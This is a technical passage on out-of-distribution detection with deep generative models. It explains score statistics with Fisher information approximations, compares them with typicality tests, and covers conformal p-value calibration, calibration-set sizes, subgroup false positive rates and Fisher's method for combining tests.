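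The score statistic estimates the benefit of refitting from the gradient at $\theta_0$ alone. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters,

$$\ell(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx \ell(\theta_0) + g^\top \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top I(\theta_0)\,\delta,$$

where the Fisher information stands in for the curvature of the log-likelihood, which it equals on average under the model. The right-hand side is largest at $\delta = I(\theta_0)^{-1} g$, where the gain over $\ell(\theta_0)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top I(\theta_0)^{-1} g$. Twice this gain is the likelihood ratio statistic, so the two statistics agree to this order. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and known variance, the expansion is exact and all four tests coincide.

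Refitting a deep network to one image could move its parameters far from $\theta_0$, where the expansion no longer holds. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula by considering a refit to the model's $N$ training images plus the new one, which changes the parameters by only about $I(\theta_0)^{-1} g / N$. The quadratic approximation is easier to justify for such a small change.

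### Approximating the Fisher information

The Fisher matrix has $P \times P$ entries. For Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model, which has about 44 million parameters, the matrix would take up about 7,700 terabytes, and inverting it takes time that grows with the cube of $P$. The inverse may not exist. In many networks, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so the likelihood has no slope in that direction for any input and the Fisher information along it is zero.

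Bergamin and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix. They compute the gradient of each of the $T$ training images, square every entry and average the results:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_j(x_t)^2, \qquad S(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{P} \frac{g_j(x)^2}{D_j + \varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The average is defined over samples from the model, but generating many images with PixelCNN++ is slow, so the authors reuse the training data. The two averages agree if the model fits well. Yann LeCun used a similar diagonal approximation for another matrix in 1987 and called it "outrageously simplifying" because it ignores every correlation between parameters.

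The scaling matters when some parameters have much larger gradients than others. Suppose a model has two parameters whose gradients on training images are typically about 100 and 0.1 in size, and a new image gives gradients of 100 and 1. The raw squared length is 10,001, almost the same as the usual 10,000.01. After scaling, the new image scores $1 + 100 = 101$, compared with an average of 2 for training images.

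Bergamin and colleagues compared the raw gradient norm with the scaled statistic on models trained on SVHN house numbers, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data. The table gives the AUROCs. RMSProp and Adam are the optimisers used to train the two Glow models.

| Model trained on SVHN | Raw gradient norm | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.267 | 0.954 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.918 | 0.982 |
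| Glow (Adam) | 0.566 | 0.964 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.101 | 0.986 |

With the datasets swapped, the raw norm does better than the score statistic for all five models tested, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 against 0.64 to 0.79. For the hierarchical VAE, however, the raw norm's AUROC of 0.807 on that task has little to do with whether the images are familiar to the model. House numbers tend to have larger raw gradients than photographs whichever of the two datasets the VAE was trained on, so the raw norm works when the VAE was trained on photographs and fails when it was trained on house numbers. PixelCNN++ shows the same pattern. The score statistic's AUROC stays above 0.5 in both directions for every model, which is a reason to prefer it when the out-distribution is unknown.

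Bergamin and colleagues suggest that error from the diagonal approximation may be one reason the score statistic does worse with the larger models they use for natural images. Dauncey and colleagues object to the fixed $\varepsilon$ because gradients in some layers can be so small that $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator and removes those layers' contribution.

### Changes of coordinates

The score statistic avoids the coordinate objection to typicality. Replacing $x$ with $T(x)$, for a smooth invertible map $T$, subtracts the volume term $\log\left|\det \partial T/\partial x\right|$ from the log density. This term depends on the input but not on $\theta$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Dauncey and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log density is the same in both coordinate systems, as is the gradient of a VAE's likelihood bound.

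The volume term can be large. Dauncey and colleagues calculated how much the log density of 20 CIFAR-10 images changes when each pixel's colour is expressed as hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 experiments differed by only about 1.07, so changing colour coordinates could reverse which of two images has the higher density.

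The score statistic does not change when the standard Gaussian is rewritten in cumulative probabilities, which made the typicality statistic zero everywhere. For a model with an unknown mean, the gradient of the log density with respect to that mean is still the original vector $x$, and the score statistic is still $\|x\|^2$. This invariance holds for one fixed model written in two coordinate systems, but a network trained from scratch on hue and saturation would generally be a different model with different gradients.

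Detectors that use the gradient with respect to the input lack this protection, because the volume term depends on the input. Barkley and colleagues use one such detector, the ratio of diffusion score to curvature. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) uses another, the length of the input gradient of a network trained on CIFAR-10 to give the negative log density up to an unknown constant. Its average AUROC is 0.763 on SVHN and a collection of texture photographs. The unknown constant does not affect this gradient, but a change of pixel coordinates would.

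A second kind of invariance concerns the parameters. If $\phi$ is another set of parameters for the same family of models and $J = \partial\phi/\partial\theta$, then $g_\theta = J^\top g_\phi$ and $I_\theta = J^\top I_\phi J$. The factors of $J$ cancel in $g^\top I^{-1} g$, so the exact score statistic does not depend on how we parameterise the model. The approximations keep only part of this property:

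- The diagonal approximation survives rescaling each parameter separately, apart from the small effect of $\varepsilon$, but changes when new parameters mix the old ones.
- The raw gradient norm survives a rotation of the parameters but changes when we rescale some of them, even if the model's distribution stays the same.

### Where each statistic fails

Bergamin and colleagues use two Gaussian examples to show that the score and typicality statistics detect different things. In both, the inliers follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and the model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean, which training has correctly set to zero. For $n$ inputs, up to a constant factor, the score statistic is $\|x_1 + \dots + x_n\|^2$, and the typicality statistic is

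$$\left|\frac{\|x_1\|^2 + \dots + \|x_n\|^2}{2n} - \frac{D}{2}\right|.$$

In the first example, two OOD inputs come from the same Gaussian restricted to positive values in every coordinate. Each coordinate is then distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable. Taking absolute values does not change squares, so $\|x\|^2$ has the same distribution as for inliers. The typicality statistic depends only on these squared lengths, so it has no power in any dimension.

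The score statistic uses the sum of the two inputs. For two inliers, each coordinate of the sum has mean 0 and variance 2, so the statistic averages $2D$. For the positive inputs, each coordinate has mean $\mu = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_{1j} + x_{2j})^2\big] = 1 + 1 + 2\mu^2 = 2 + \frac{4}{\pi}.$$

The average rises by $4D/\pi$. With $D = 3{,}072$, it rises from 6,144 to about 10,055. The standard deviation among inliers is $\sqrt{8D} \approx 157$, so the difference is about 25 standard deviations and detection is practically certain.

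This example needs two inputs because the score statistic for a single input is $\|x\|^2$, which has no more power than typicality against the positive Gaussian. In this model it is also a decreasing function of the log-likelihood, so flagging large values is the same as Bishop's rule. One input can be enough if one parameter affects many coordinates, as in a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. Suppose a single number $\theta$ gives the mean of all $D$ coordinates. The gradient is then $\sum_j x_j$, the Fisher information is $D$, and the statistic is $(\sum_j x_j)^2/D$. It averages 1 for inliers and about 1,956 for a single positive input.

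The second example is the reverse case, a single OOD input at the origin. The typicality test flags it because its log-likelihood is far above the average. The score statistic is 0, its smallest possible value, because the input lies at the fitted mean, where no change of mean would raise its likelihood. A test that flags large values of the statistic therefore accepts the input, with a p-value of 1.

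Adding a parameter for the overall scale of the Gaussian doesn't rescue the score test. The gradient with respect to the logarithm of the scale is $\|x\|^2 - D$, with Fisher information $2D$, so the new parameter contributes

$$\frac{(\|x\|^2 - D)^2}{2D}.$$

This is the square of the typicality statistic, rescaled. At the origin it equals $D/2 = 1{,}536$, compared with an average of 1 for inliers. But the $D$ mean parameters together contribute 0 at the origin and 3,072 on average for inliers. The total is therefore 1,536 at the origin and about 3,073 for an average inlier, so the test accepts the origin as an inlier. Examining the two groups of parameters separately would show that it is OOD.

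### Statistics for separate layers

Choi et al. and Dauncey et al. both treat each layer of the network separately. ROSE, the method of Choi et al., computes a score statistic for each layer and approximates the layer's Fisher matrix in a way that, unlike the diagonal approximation, accounts for some of the correlations between the layer's weights. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight between input $i$ and output $j$ is $h_i \delta_j$, where $h$ holds the layer's inputs and $\delta$ the gradients with respect to its outputs. ROSE treats $h$ and $\delta$ as independent, which turns the layer's Fisher matrix into a Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the small matrices have 320,000 entries between them, compared with 25.6 billion in the full matrix. ROSE then re-estimates the variance along the directions that the small matrices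 define.

ROSE subtracts each layer's training average, divides by its standard deviation and takes the largest result over all layers, counting negative values as zero. With VAEs, its AUROC is 0.995 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.907 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.161 and 0.081 for the plain likelihood. The gains are uneven, however, as ROSE hardly separates CIFAR-10 from LSUN scenes with the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 (0.526), and its AUROC on MNIST is only 0.562 with a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST.

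Dauncey and colleagues use a simpler approximation within each layer. Their Glow model has 1,353 layers, whose gradients differ by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the norm of the whole gradient. For each layer, they compute the squared gradient norm $f_j(x)$ without any matrix and fit a normal distribution to the values of $\log f_j$ on held-out inliers. Their detection statistic sums the negative log densities of the input's values over the layers. Multiplying all of a layer's parameters by a constant only shifts $\log f_j$, so the result doesn't change, but rescaling single parameters within a layer can change it. The normal density falls on both sides of its mean, so unusually small gradients also count as evidence that an input is out of distribution, whereas ROSE discards them.

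To justify dropping the matrix, they estimated parts of it for small samples of weights and found diagonal entries about five times as large as the others. This is modest support, because each row of the matrix for a layer with thousands of weights contains thousands of off-diagonal entries, which can add up even if each matters little by itself. Summing over layers also assumes that the layers are independent, but the measured correlations were weak only for distant layers and strong for neighbouring ones.

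The comparison with typicality covers five image datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (small versions of varied photographs). Each serves as the training data with the other four as OOD data, giving 20 pairs. For single images under Glow, the layer-wise method has the higher AUROC on 17 pairs and averages 0.852, against 0.726 for typicality. With batches of five images, its AUROC exceeds 0.94 on all but two pairs, both with ImageNet32 as the training data.

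Under diffusion models, each method does better on ten dataset pairs when tested on single images, and their average AUROCs are close, at 0.726 for layer-wise gradients and 0.704 for typicality. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality reaches 0.901 and the layer-wise method only 0.557. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow's larger number of layers may explain its advantage. Both methods perform poorly on single images with a VAE that generates poor samples. Dauncey and colleagues did not run the methods of Choi or Bergamin and colleagues, and do not claim to outperform them. The three groups trained their own models, so their published AUROCs do not show which approximation is best.

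Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, found that layer-wise gradients from Glow models stopped early in training mostly detected OOD images as well as those from fully trained models, or better. This differs from the idea behind the score test, which suggests that a fully trained model should work best because the training gradients average to zero only once training is complete. With simple training data such as SVHN, the gap between the gradient norms of inliers and OOD images shrank as training continued, until the two groups overlapped.

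### Score and typicality as distances between averages

Both statistics are cases of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of data. To compute it, one chooses a feature map $\Phi$, which turns each input into a number or a vector, and averages the features over each set. If $a_{\text{train}}$ is the average over the training data and $a_{\text{new}}$ the average over the new inputs, then

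$$\text{MMD} = \|a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{new}}\|.$$ With $\Phi(x) = \log p(x)$, the MMD is the typicality statistic. With $\Phi(x) = I(\theta_0)^{-1/2} g(x)$, a choice known as the Fisher kernel, it is nearly the score statistic. At the parameters that maximise the likelihood of the training data, the average training gradient is zero, so only the second term remains. Its length is the square root of the score statistic, up to a constant. Bergamin and colleagues confirmed the match in their experiments. For PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN, both versions have an AUROC of 0.954 on CIFAR-10.

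Without the Fisher scaling, the match can fail. For the hierarchical VAE trained on SVHN, subtracting the average training gradient raises the AUROC of the raw norm from 0.101 to 0.451. This model's average gradient is evidently too far from zero for the subtraction to make little difference to the raw norm.

The same view covers classifier-based detectors that measure an input's distance to the nearest class. Bergamin and colleagues show that this distance, known as the Mahalanobis score, is approximately an MMD with a Fisher kernel when the classes are well separated and equally common.

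Even in large batches, the score statistic misses any out-distribution whose average gradient is zero, just as typicality misses OOD data with the same average log-likelihood as the inliers. No small change to the model's parameters would improve the fit to such data. In the Gaussian model with an adjustable mean, the score statistic misses every out-distribution with mean zero.

### The cost of per-input gradients

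The typicality statistic needs only the likelihood, but the score statistic also needs a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient. Training software normally sums the gradients of all the images in a batch, because an optimiser needs only the sum. A detector that scores images one by one needs each gradient separately, because the length of each gradient can't be recovered from the sum. Bergamin and colleagues processed every image on its own, including all the training images used to compute the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. This is slower than processing images in parallel, although they mention that the BackPACK library can compute separate gradients within a batch. Each gradient is as large as the model itself, about 176 megabytes for a Glow with 44 million parameters. Testing a whole batch from one source takes less computation, because it uses only the summed gradient.

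ROSE computes the Fisher approximation only once, and Choi and colleagues got good results even with very small samples of training images. On a single graphics card, ROSE then processed about 110 images a second with a VAE, compared with about 2.5 for likelihood regret. Diffusion models are much slower if the detector uses the full likelihood bound. Dauncey and colleagues report that the forward and backward passes through all 1,000 noise levels take about one minute per image. They used only the term for the lowest noise level, which needs a single pass in each direction.

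## From a detection statistic to a controlled false positive rate

For deep networks, no formula reliably gives the p-value of a typicality or score statistic. A detector can instead estimate it by counting how many calibration inputs have a value at least as large as the test input's.

### Empirical and conformal p-values

Suppose a detector has computed its statistic for $n$ calibration inputs, with results $T_1, \dots, T_n$, and now computes $T(x)$ for a new input. There are two ways to turn the count of larger calibration values into a p-value:

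$$p_{\text{emp}}(x) = \frac{\#\{i : T_i \ge T(x)\}}{n}, \qquad p_{\text{conf}}(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \ge T(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The first is the empirical p-value, and the second is the conformal p-value, which counts the new input along with the calibration inputs. If 11 of 999 calibration photographs reach the house-number image's statistic of 7.2, the empirical p-value is $11/999 \approx 0.011$ and the conformal p-value is $12/1000 = 0.012$.

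The difference matters most for extreme inputs. If no calibration value reaches $T(x)$, the empirical p-value is zero, so the detector flags the input however small $\alpha$ is. With 99 calibration inputs, a new inlier scores above all of them about once in 100 trials, so a detector that uses empirical p-values and aims for a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 1% of inliers. In general, if there are no ties, the empirical p-value gives a false positive rate of $(\lfloor n\alpha \rfloor + 1)/(n+1)$, where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests whether tables of data have shifted, gives $1/(n+1)$ as the most by which the false positive rate of such a rule can exceed $\alpha$. The 50-batch threshold of the typicality test has a similar flaw.

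### The rank argument

Thresholding the conformal p-value at the target rate keeps the false positive rate at or below that target, provided that the calibration inputs and the new inlier are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Images from a finite pool that are randomly split into a calibration set and a test set are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

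The proof uses only ranks. Write $T_{n+1}$ for $T(x)$, and let $R_j$ be the number of the $n+1$ values that are at least as large as $T_j$, including $T_j$ itself. Then $p_{\text{conf}}(x) = R_{n+1}/(n+1)$, and the argument has three steps:

1. For any whole number $k$, at most $k$ of the $n+1$ values have a rank $R_j \le k$. To see this, take the smallest value that has such a rank. Its rank counts every other value of this kind, and it is at most $k$.
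2. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its rank is therefore at most $k$ with probability at most $k/(n+1)$.
3. The detector flags the input when $R_{n+1} \le (n+1)\alpha$. Setting $k = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$ gives

$$\Pr\big(p_{\text{conf}}(X) \le \alpha\big) \le \frac{\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Without ties, exactly $k$ values have a rank of at most $k$, so the first inequality becomes an equality. Ties can only lower the true rate. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) reach the same conclusion by comparing the p-value with one that breaks ties at random.

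The proof holds for any generative model, provided the rule for computing $T$ was fixed without the calibration inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) stresses the same point for prediction intervals, whose guarantee holds even when the model fits the data very badly and the sample is small. But calibration cannot make a poor statistic better at detecting OOD inputs. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number would have a false positive rate of 5% at $\alpha = 0.05$, but it would also flag only 5% of OOD inputs.

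### The true rate for one calibration set

The probability in the proof is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that if many teams each collected their own calibration set, their false positive rates would average at most $\alpha$. But any one team's rate may be above or below $\alpha$ for as long as it keeps the same calibration set.

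We can work out how much the rate varies. Let $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. Flagging inputs with $p_{\text{conf}} \le \alpha$ is the same as flagging those whose statistic exceeds the $\ell$-th largest calibration value. For each calibration input, let $U_i$ be the share of all inliers with a larger statistic. If the inputs are independent and $T$ has a continuous distribution, the $U_i$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The true false positive rate is the $\ell$-th smallest of them, which has a Beta distribution:

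$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\ell}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\ell\,(n+1-\ell)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

Bates and colleagues credit this result to a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk. In the smallest case, with one calibration input and $\alpha = 0.5$, the detector flags any input whose statistic exceeds that of the calibration input. The true false positive rate is then $U_1$, which is uniform, and this agrees with the result because Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. In general, the rate exceeds $u$ exactly when fewer than $\ell$ of the $U_i$ are at most $u$, so the probability of this is a sum of binomial probabilities. For $\ell = 1$, it is $(1-u)^n$.

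With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, $\ell = 50$ and the true rate follows Beta(50, 950). Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 1001} \approx 0.0069$, or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a true rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, which is close enough for many purposes.

With the same calibration set and a 0.1% target, $\ell = 1$ and the detector flags only inputs that score above every calibration value. The mean false positive rate is still 0.1%, but the standard deviation is also about 0.1%. The true rate has a $(1 - 0.002)^{999} \approx 13.5\%$ chance of being more than double the target and about a 5% chance of being more than triple. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation divided by the mean is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. Precision therefore depends on how many calibration values lie near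 or above the threshold, which is about 50 in the first case and one in the second.

Novello and colleagues checked the Beta distribution on real images. They divided an additional set of about 530,000 SVHN images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. They used each set to choose a threshold targeting a 10% false positive rate, then measured the actual rate on the more than 520,000 other images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had nearly the parameters the theory predicts. For calibration sets of this size, the predicted standard deviation of the false positive rate is 0.3 percentage points.

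### When the calibration set is too small

With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For 99 calibration inputs this is 0.01, so a detector with a 0.1% threshold never flags anything, whatever the model or input. Its false positive rate and power are both zero. To be able to flag an input at threshold $\alpha$, a detector needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration inputs, which is 999 for 0.1%.

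Randomisation removes this floor. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study the p-value

$$p_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{A + (E+1)\,U}{n+1},$$

where $A$ is the number of calibration values larger than $T(x)$, $E$ is the number equal to it, and $U$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For exchangeable inliers this p-value is exactly uniform, even with ties. An input that exceeds all 99 calibration values gets a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, and a detector at 0.1% flags it one time in ten. The average false positive rate is now exactly 0.1%, but the power cannot exceed 10%, because even the most extreme OOD input must also win the draw. Deng and Fu conclude that smoothing does not generally substitute for a larger calibration set. They also show that the random numbers must not depend on the statistics. When a detector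 tests several inputs and gives the smallest draws to the ones with the largest statistics, even a single p-value can become invalid.

Another approach uses the available inliers more efficiently. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes cross-conformal calibration, which divides the data into $K$ parts and trains $K$ models, each on all parts but one. Every input then gets a statistic from a model that did not train on it, so all of them can be used for calibration. The exact guarantee of the rank argument no longer applies, and the weaker guarantees that replace it vary by method. Training also takes $K$ times as long, which is a serious drawback for large generative models. The paper's software can also fit a smooth density to the calibration values. This gives arbitrarily small p-values but no finite-sample guarantee, because the fitted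 curve extrapolates the tail beyond the data.

### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

A team that wants assurance about the false positive rate it gets from its own calibration set can use a stricter threshold. Suppose it has 999 calibration inputs and wants 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. The true rate follows a Beta distribution, which implies that the team should flag only inputs above the 41st largest calibration value instead of the 50th. The average false positive rate then falls from 5% to 4.1%, but the detector also misses the OOD inputs whose statistics lie between the two thresholds. For a 0.1% target, 999 inputs are too few, because even the strictest available threshold, the largest calibration value, has a true rate above 0.1% with probability $0.999^{999} \approx 37\%$.

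The table lists the calibration-set sizes from these formulas. The third column shows the smallest size at which flagging only inputs above every calibration value gives 90% confidence. At that size, the average false positive rate is less than half the target, so a larger set is worth using to increase power. The last column applies to ordinary conformal p-values.

| Target FPR | Smallest set that can flag anything | Smallest set for 90% confidence that the true rate is within the target | Set for which the standard deviation is a tenth of the target |
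|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | about 900 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | about 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | about 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | about 99,900 |

Cruder bounds can greatly overstate these requirements. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true rate exceeds $\alpha + \gamma$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$. Keeping a detector with a 0.1% target below 0.2% with 90% confidence takes about 1.15 million calibration inputs under this bound, but only 1,151 under the Beta distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it doesn't account for small rates varying less than large ones.

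The stricter threshold protects a single target chosen in advance. Users often want to look at the results before choosing a threshold, or to pass the p-values on to another procedure. For this purpose Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values, which satisfy

$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\big(p_{\text{cc}}(X) \le t \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \le t \ \text{ for all } t\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

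The inner probability is over new inliers, and the outer one is over the draw of the calibration set. With $\delta = 0.1$, the p-values are valid at every threshold simultaneously for at least 90% of calibration sets.

The construction starts from the sorted uniform variables $U_{(1)} \le \dots \le U_{(n)}$, which are the true false positive rates at the $n$ possible thresholds. It requires numbers $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $U_{(i)}$ is at most $b_i$. The detector then replaces the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. Many sequences $b_1, \dots, b_n$ satisfy the requirement, and they differ in how much they raise each p-value. A standard bound on distribution functions adds the same amount, $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$, to every p-value. With $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 0.039, so testing below that level is impossible. The sequence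 that Bates and colleagues derive from the generalised Simes inequality is much tighter for small p-values. It raises 0.001 to only 0.0046 and 0.025 to 0.0377.

With this adjustment, a test at 5% flags only inputs whose ordinary conformal p-value is at most 3.3%. The cutoff was 4.1% for a single threshold fixed in advance, so being free to choose the threshold later reduces power somewhat further. More data recovers only part of this loss, because the Simes adjustment keeps the effective level at or below three-quarters of the nominal one however large the calibration set is. Bates and colleagues therefore also offer a version tuned by simulation, which matches the Simes sequence for the smallest p-values and approaches the full nominal level for a single test as $n$ grows.

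Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to the evaluation of OOD detectors. A benchmark estimates the false positive rate at each threshold from a finite set of test inliers, and they replace this estimate with an upper bound that holds at all thresholds with probability $1-\delta$. Plotting the share of detected OOD inputs against the corrected rate gives a "conformal AUROC". On OpenOOD, a benchmark of classifier-based detectors, the correction with $\delta = 0.01$ usually lowered the AUROC by one to two points. For example, the AUROC of a detector based on distances to the nearest training examples fell from 90.70 to 89.69 on the near-OOD task for CIFAR-10. Published improvements on such benchmarks are often smaller than that, but they may still be real, since detectors tested on the same images share much of the sampling error. On ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets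 with generally smaller test sets, the corrections were larger and more variable. The share of detected OOD inputs is not corrected and remains an ordinary estimate from the OOD test set.

### False positive rates within subgroups

The guarantees so far apply to the false positive rate over all inliers, which can be 5% even when the rate in a rare group is much higher. For example, a detector for photographs of skin lesions might receive 10,000 inlier photographs, 200 of them from an older camera. The model saw few photographs from this camera in training and assigns them large detection statistics. If the detector flags 100 of these 200 and 400 of the other 9,800, the false positive rate is 50% for the older camera and 4.1% for the rest. The overall rate is 500 out of 10,000, or exactly 5%, so checking only that rate would not reveal the problem, even though a clinic that owns only the older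 camera would have half its valid photographs rejected.

Uneven false positive rates also occur with real generative models. In *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2025), the detection statistic is the negative log-likelihood of a normalizing flow trained on particle-collision data, with 500 events for calibration. At a 10% target, the overall rate was close to the target, but the rate was slightly too low for events of medium momentum and too high for those of high momentum, where data are scarce and the estimates uncertain. This evidence is indirect, because the 20,000 test events came from the flow itself and the conformal guarantee covers only real events. In a second experiment, with autoencoders calibrated on 500 ordinary jets (sprays of particles), the overall rate was again close to the target, but the rate fell steadily as the jets' momentum increased.

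Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, addresses the problem by comparing each input only with calibration inputs from its own group. For an input in group $b$, which has $n_b$ calibration inputs,

$$p_b(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in group } b : T_i \ge T(x)\}}{n_b + 1}.$$

The rank argument applies within each group, so the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ in every group and therefore overall. In a simulation with six groups, Araz and Spannowsky found that calibrating on pooled data gave inliers an average p-value of 0.66 in one group and 0.33 in another, although the overall false positive rate was correct. Group-wise calibration brought the average to 0.5 in all six groups, the expected value for uniform p-values.

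For the lesion detector, group-wise calibration would lower the older camera's false positive rate from 50% to at most 5% and allow the newer cameras' rate to rise from 4.1% to 5%. The older camera's higher threshold would also reduce the power to detect OOD inputs among its photographs, because its inliers are hard to distinguish from OOD inputs.

The detector must be able to identify each new input's group, for example from the camera model recorded in the image file. The choice of groups must not depend on the test results, and each group needs enough calibration data of its own. In a random calibration set of 1,000 photographs, about 20 would come from the older camera. The smallest possible p-value in that group would be $1/21 \approx 4.8\%$, just low enough for a 5% threshold. At that threshold, the true false positive rate would have a $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ chance of exceeding 10%,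 and a 1% threshold would never flag anything. Collecting extra photographs from the older camera is a valid remedy because each group is calibrated separately.

Group-wise calibration controls the false positive rate only for predefined groups. Araz and Spannowsky cite proofs that, for continuous data, no informative method can guarantee a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ for every possible kind of input without assumptions about the distribution. As a compromise, localised p-values give more weight to calibration inputs similar to the new one. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops a version for detecting inputs that are unusual given some of their features, and proves that its p-values are valid in finite samples. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), the error of such p-values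 for a particular kind of input equals that of the corresponding prediction sets, so bounds proved for the sets also apply to the p-values.

### Mistakes that break the guarantee before deployment

Exchangeability can fail because the data change after deployment, but a team can also break it while building the detector, most directly by calibrating on training data. Models usually assign somewhat higher likelihoods to their training images than to new images from the same source, so new inliers look unusual. Suppose the statistic is normally distributed and its average is one standard deviation lower on training images than on new inliers. A threshold that 5% of the training images exceed would then flag 26% of the new inliers. If the model had memorised its training images, nearly every new image would get the smallest possible p-value.

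Parts of the statistic, such as the entropy estimate in the typicality test or the Fisher information in the score statistic, can still come from training data. Both quantities are fixed before calibration, so the calibration inputs and new inliers remain exchangeable. But the layer-wise gradient method of Dauncey and colleagues fits normal distributions to held-out inliers, so a conformal p-value for that method would need a second held-out set for calibration.

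Calibrating several detectors on the same data and then choosing between them is a subtler mistake. Suppose a team calibrates 20 model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) on the same 999 photographs and keeps the one that flags the most OOD images. A lower threshold flags more images, and a checkpoint's threshold may be low because the model is good or because the calibration set happened to contain few extreme values for it. If the 20 checkpoints' true false positive rates varied independently and the team always picked the checkpoint with the highest, that rate would average 0.36% for a 0.1% target and about 6.4% for a 5% target. Real checkpoints resemble each other, so the excess would normally be smaller, but the team couldn't determine its size from the calibration data.

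The remedy for both mistakes is to divide the inliers into three sets: one for training, one for choosing the statistic and checkpoint, and one used only for the final calibration. Karzanov and Detyniecki needed this separation because their training procedure uses a calibration set to determine how extreme its artificial outliers should be. Because the model adapts to that set, they compute p-values on another one. Teams using a model trained by someone else can follow the same rule if they have inliers the model has never seen. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software supports this by calibrating a finished detector without retraining it.

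OOD inputs that slip into the calibration set usually make the detector too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) derives a bound for a calibration set with $n_0$ inliers and $n_1$ outliers. If a share $s$ of the outliers lies above the threshold, the false positive rate is at most about

$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0 + 1}\,(s - \alpha).$$

With 950 inliers, 50 outliers and a 5% target, the bound is close to zero if all the outliers lie above the threshold. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, the same 5% contamination lowered the false positive rate to about 0.9% but also reduced power. The rate can exceed its target only if the outliers have unusually small statistics, as house numbers do under the plain likelihood rule. If 50 of the 1,000 calibration images are house numbers and none of them lie above the threshold, the bound is about 5.3%.

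## Combining several tests into one

Calibration gives a p-value for one detection statistic at a time. Typicality and the score statistic detect different OOD inputs, so a team may want to use both. If it runs each test at a 5% false positive rate and flags any input that either test rejects, the overall rate rises to 9.75% if the tests are independent and can reach 10% if they are dependent. A combination rule instead merges the p-values into a single number, which the detector compares with one threshold. Bergamin and colleagues use a rule that Ronald Fisher published in 1925.

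### Fisher's method

Suppose $k$ tests of the hypothesis that $x$ is an inlier give the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_k$. Fisher's method has three steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each p-value.
2. Add the logarithms and multiply by $-2$, which gives
$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j.$$
3. Find the probability that a chi-squared variable with $2k$ degrees of freedom is at least as large as $X^2$. This is the combined p-value.

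The chi-squared distribution appears because the p-values of inliers are uniform. If $p$ is uniform, then $-2\ln p$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $p < e^{-t/2}$, which has probability $e^{-t/2}$, so $-2\ln p$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of $k$ independent such variables has $2k$ degrees of freedom.

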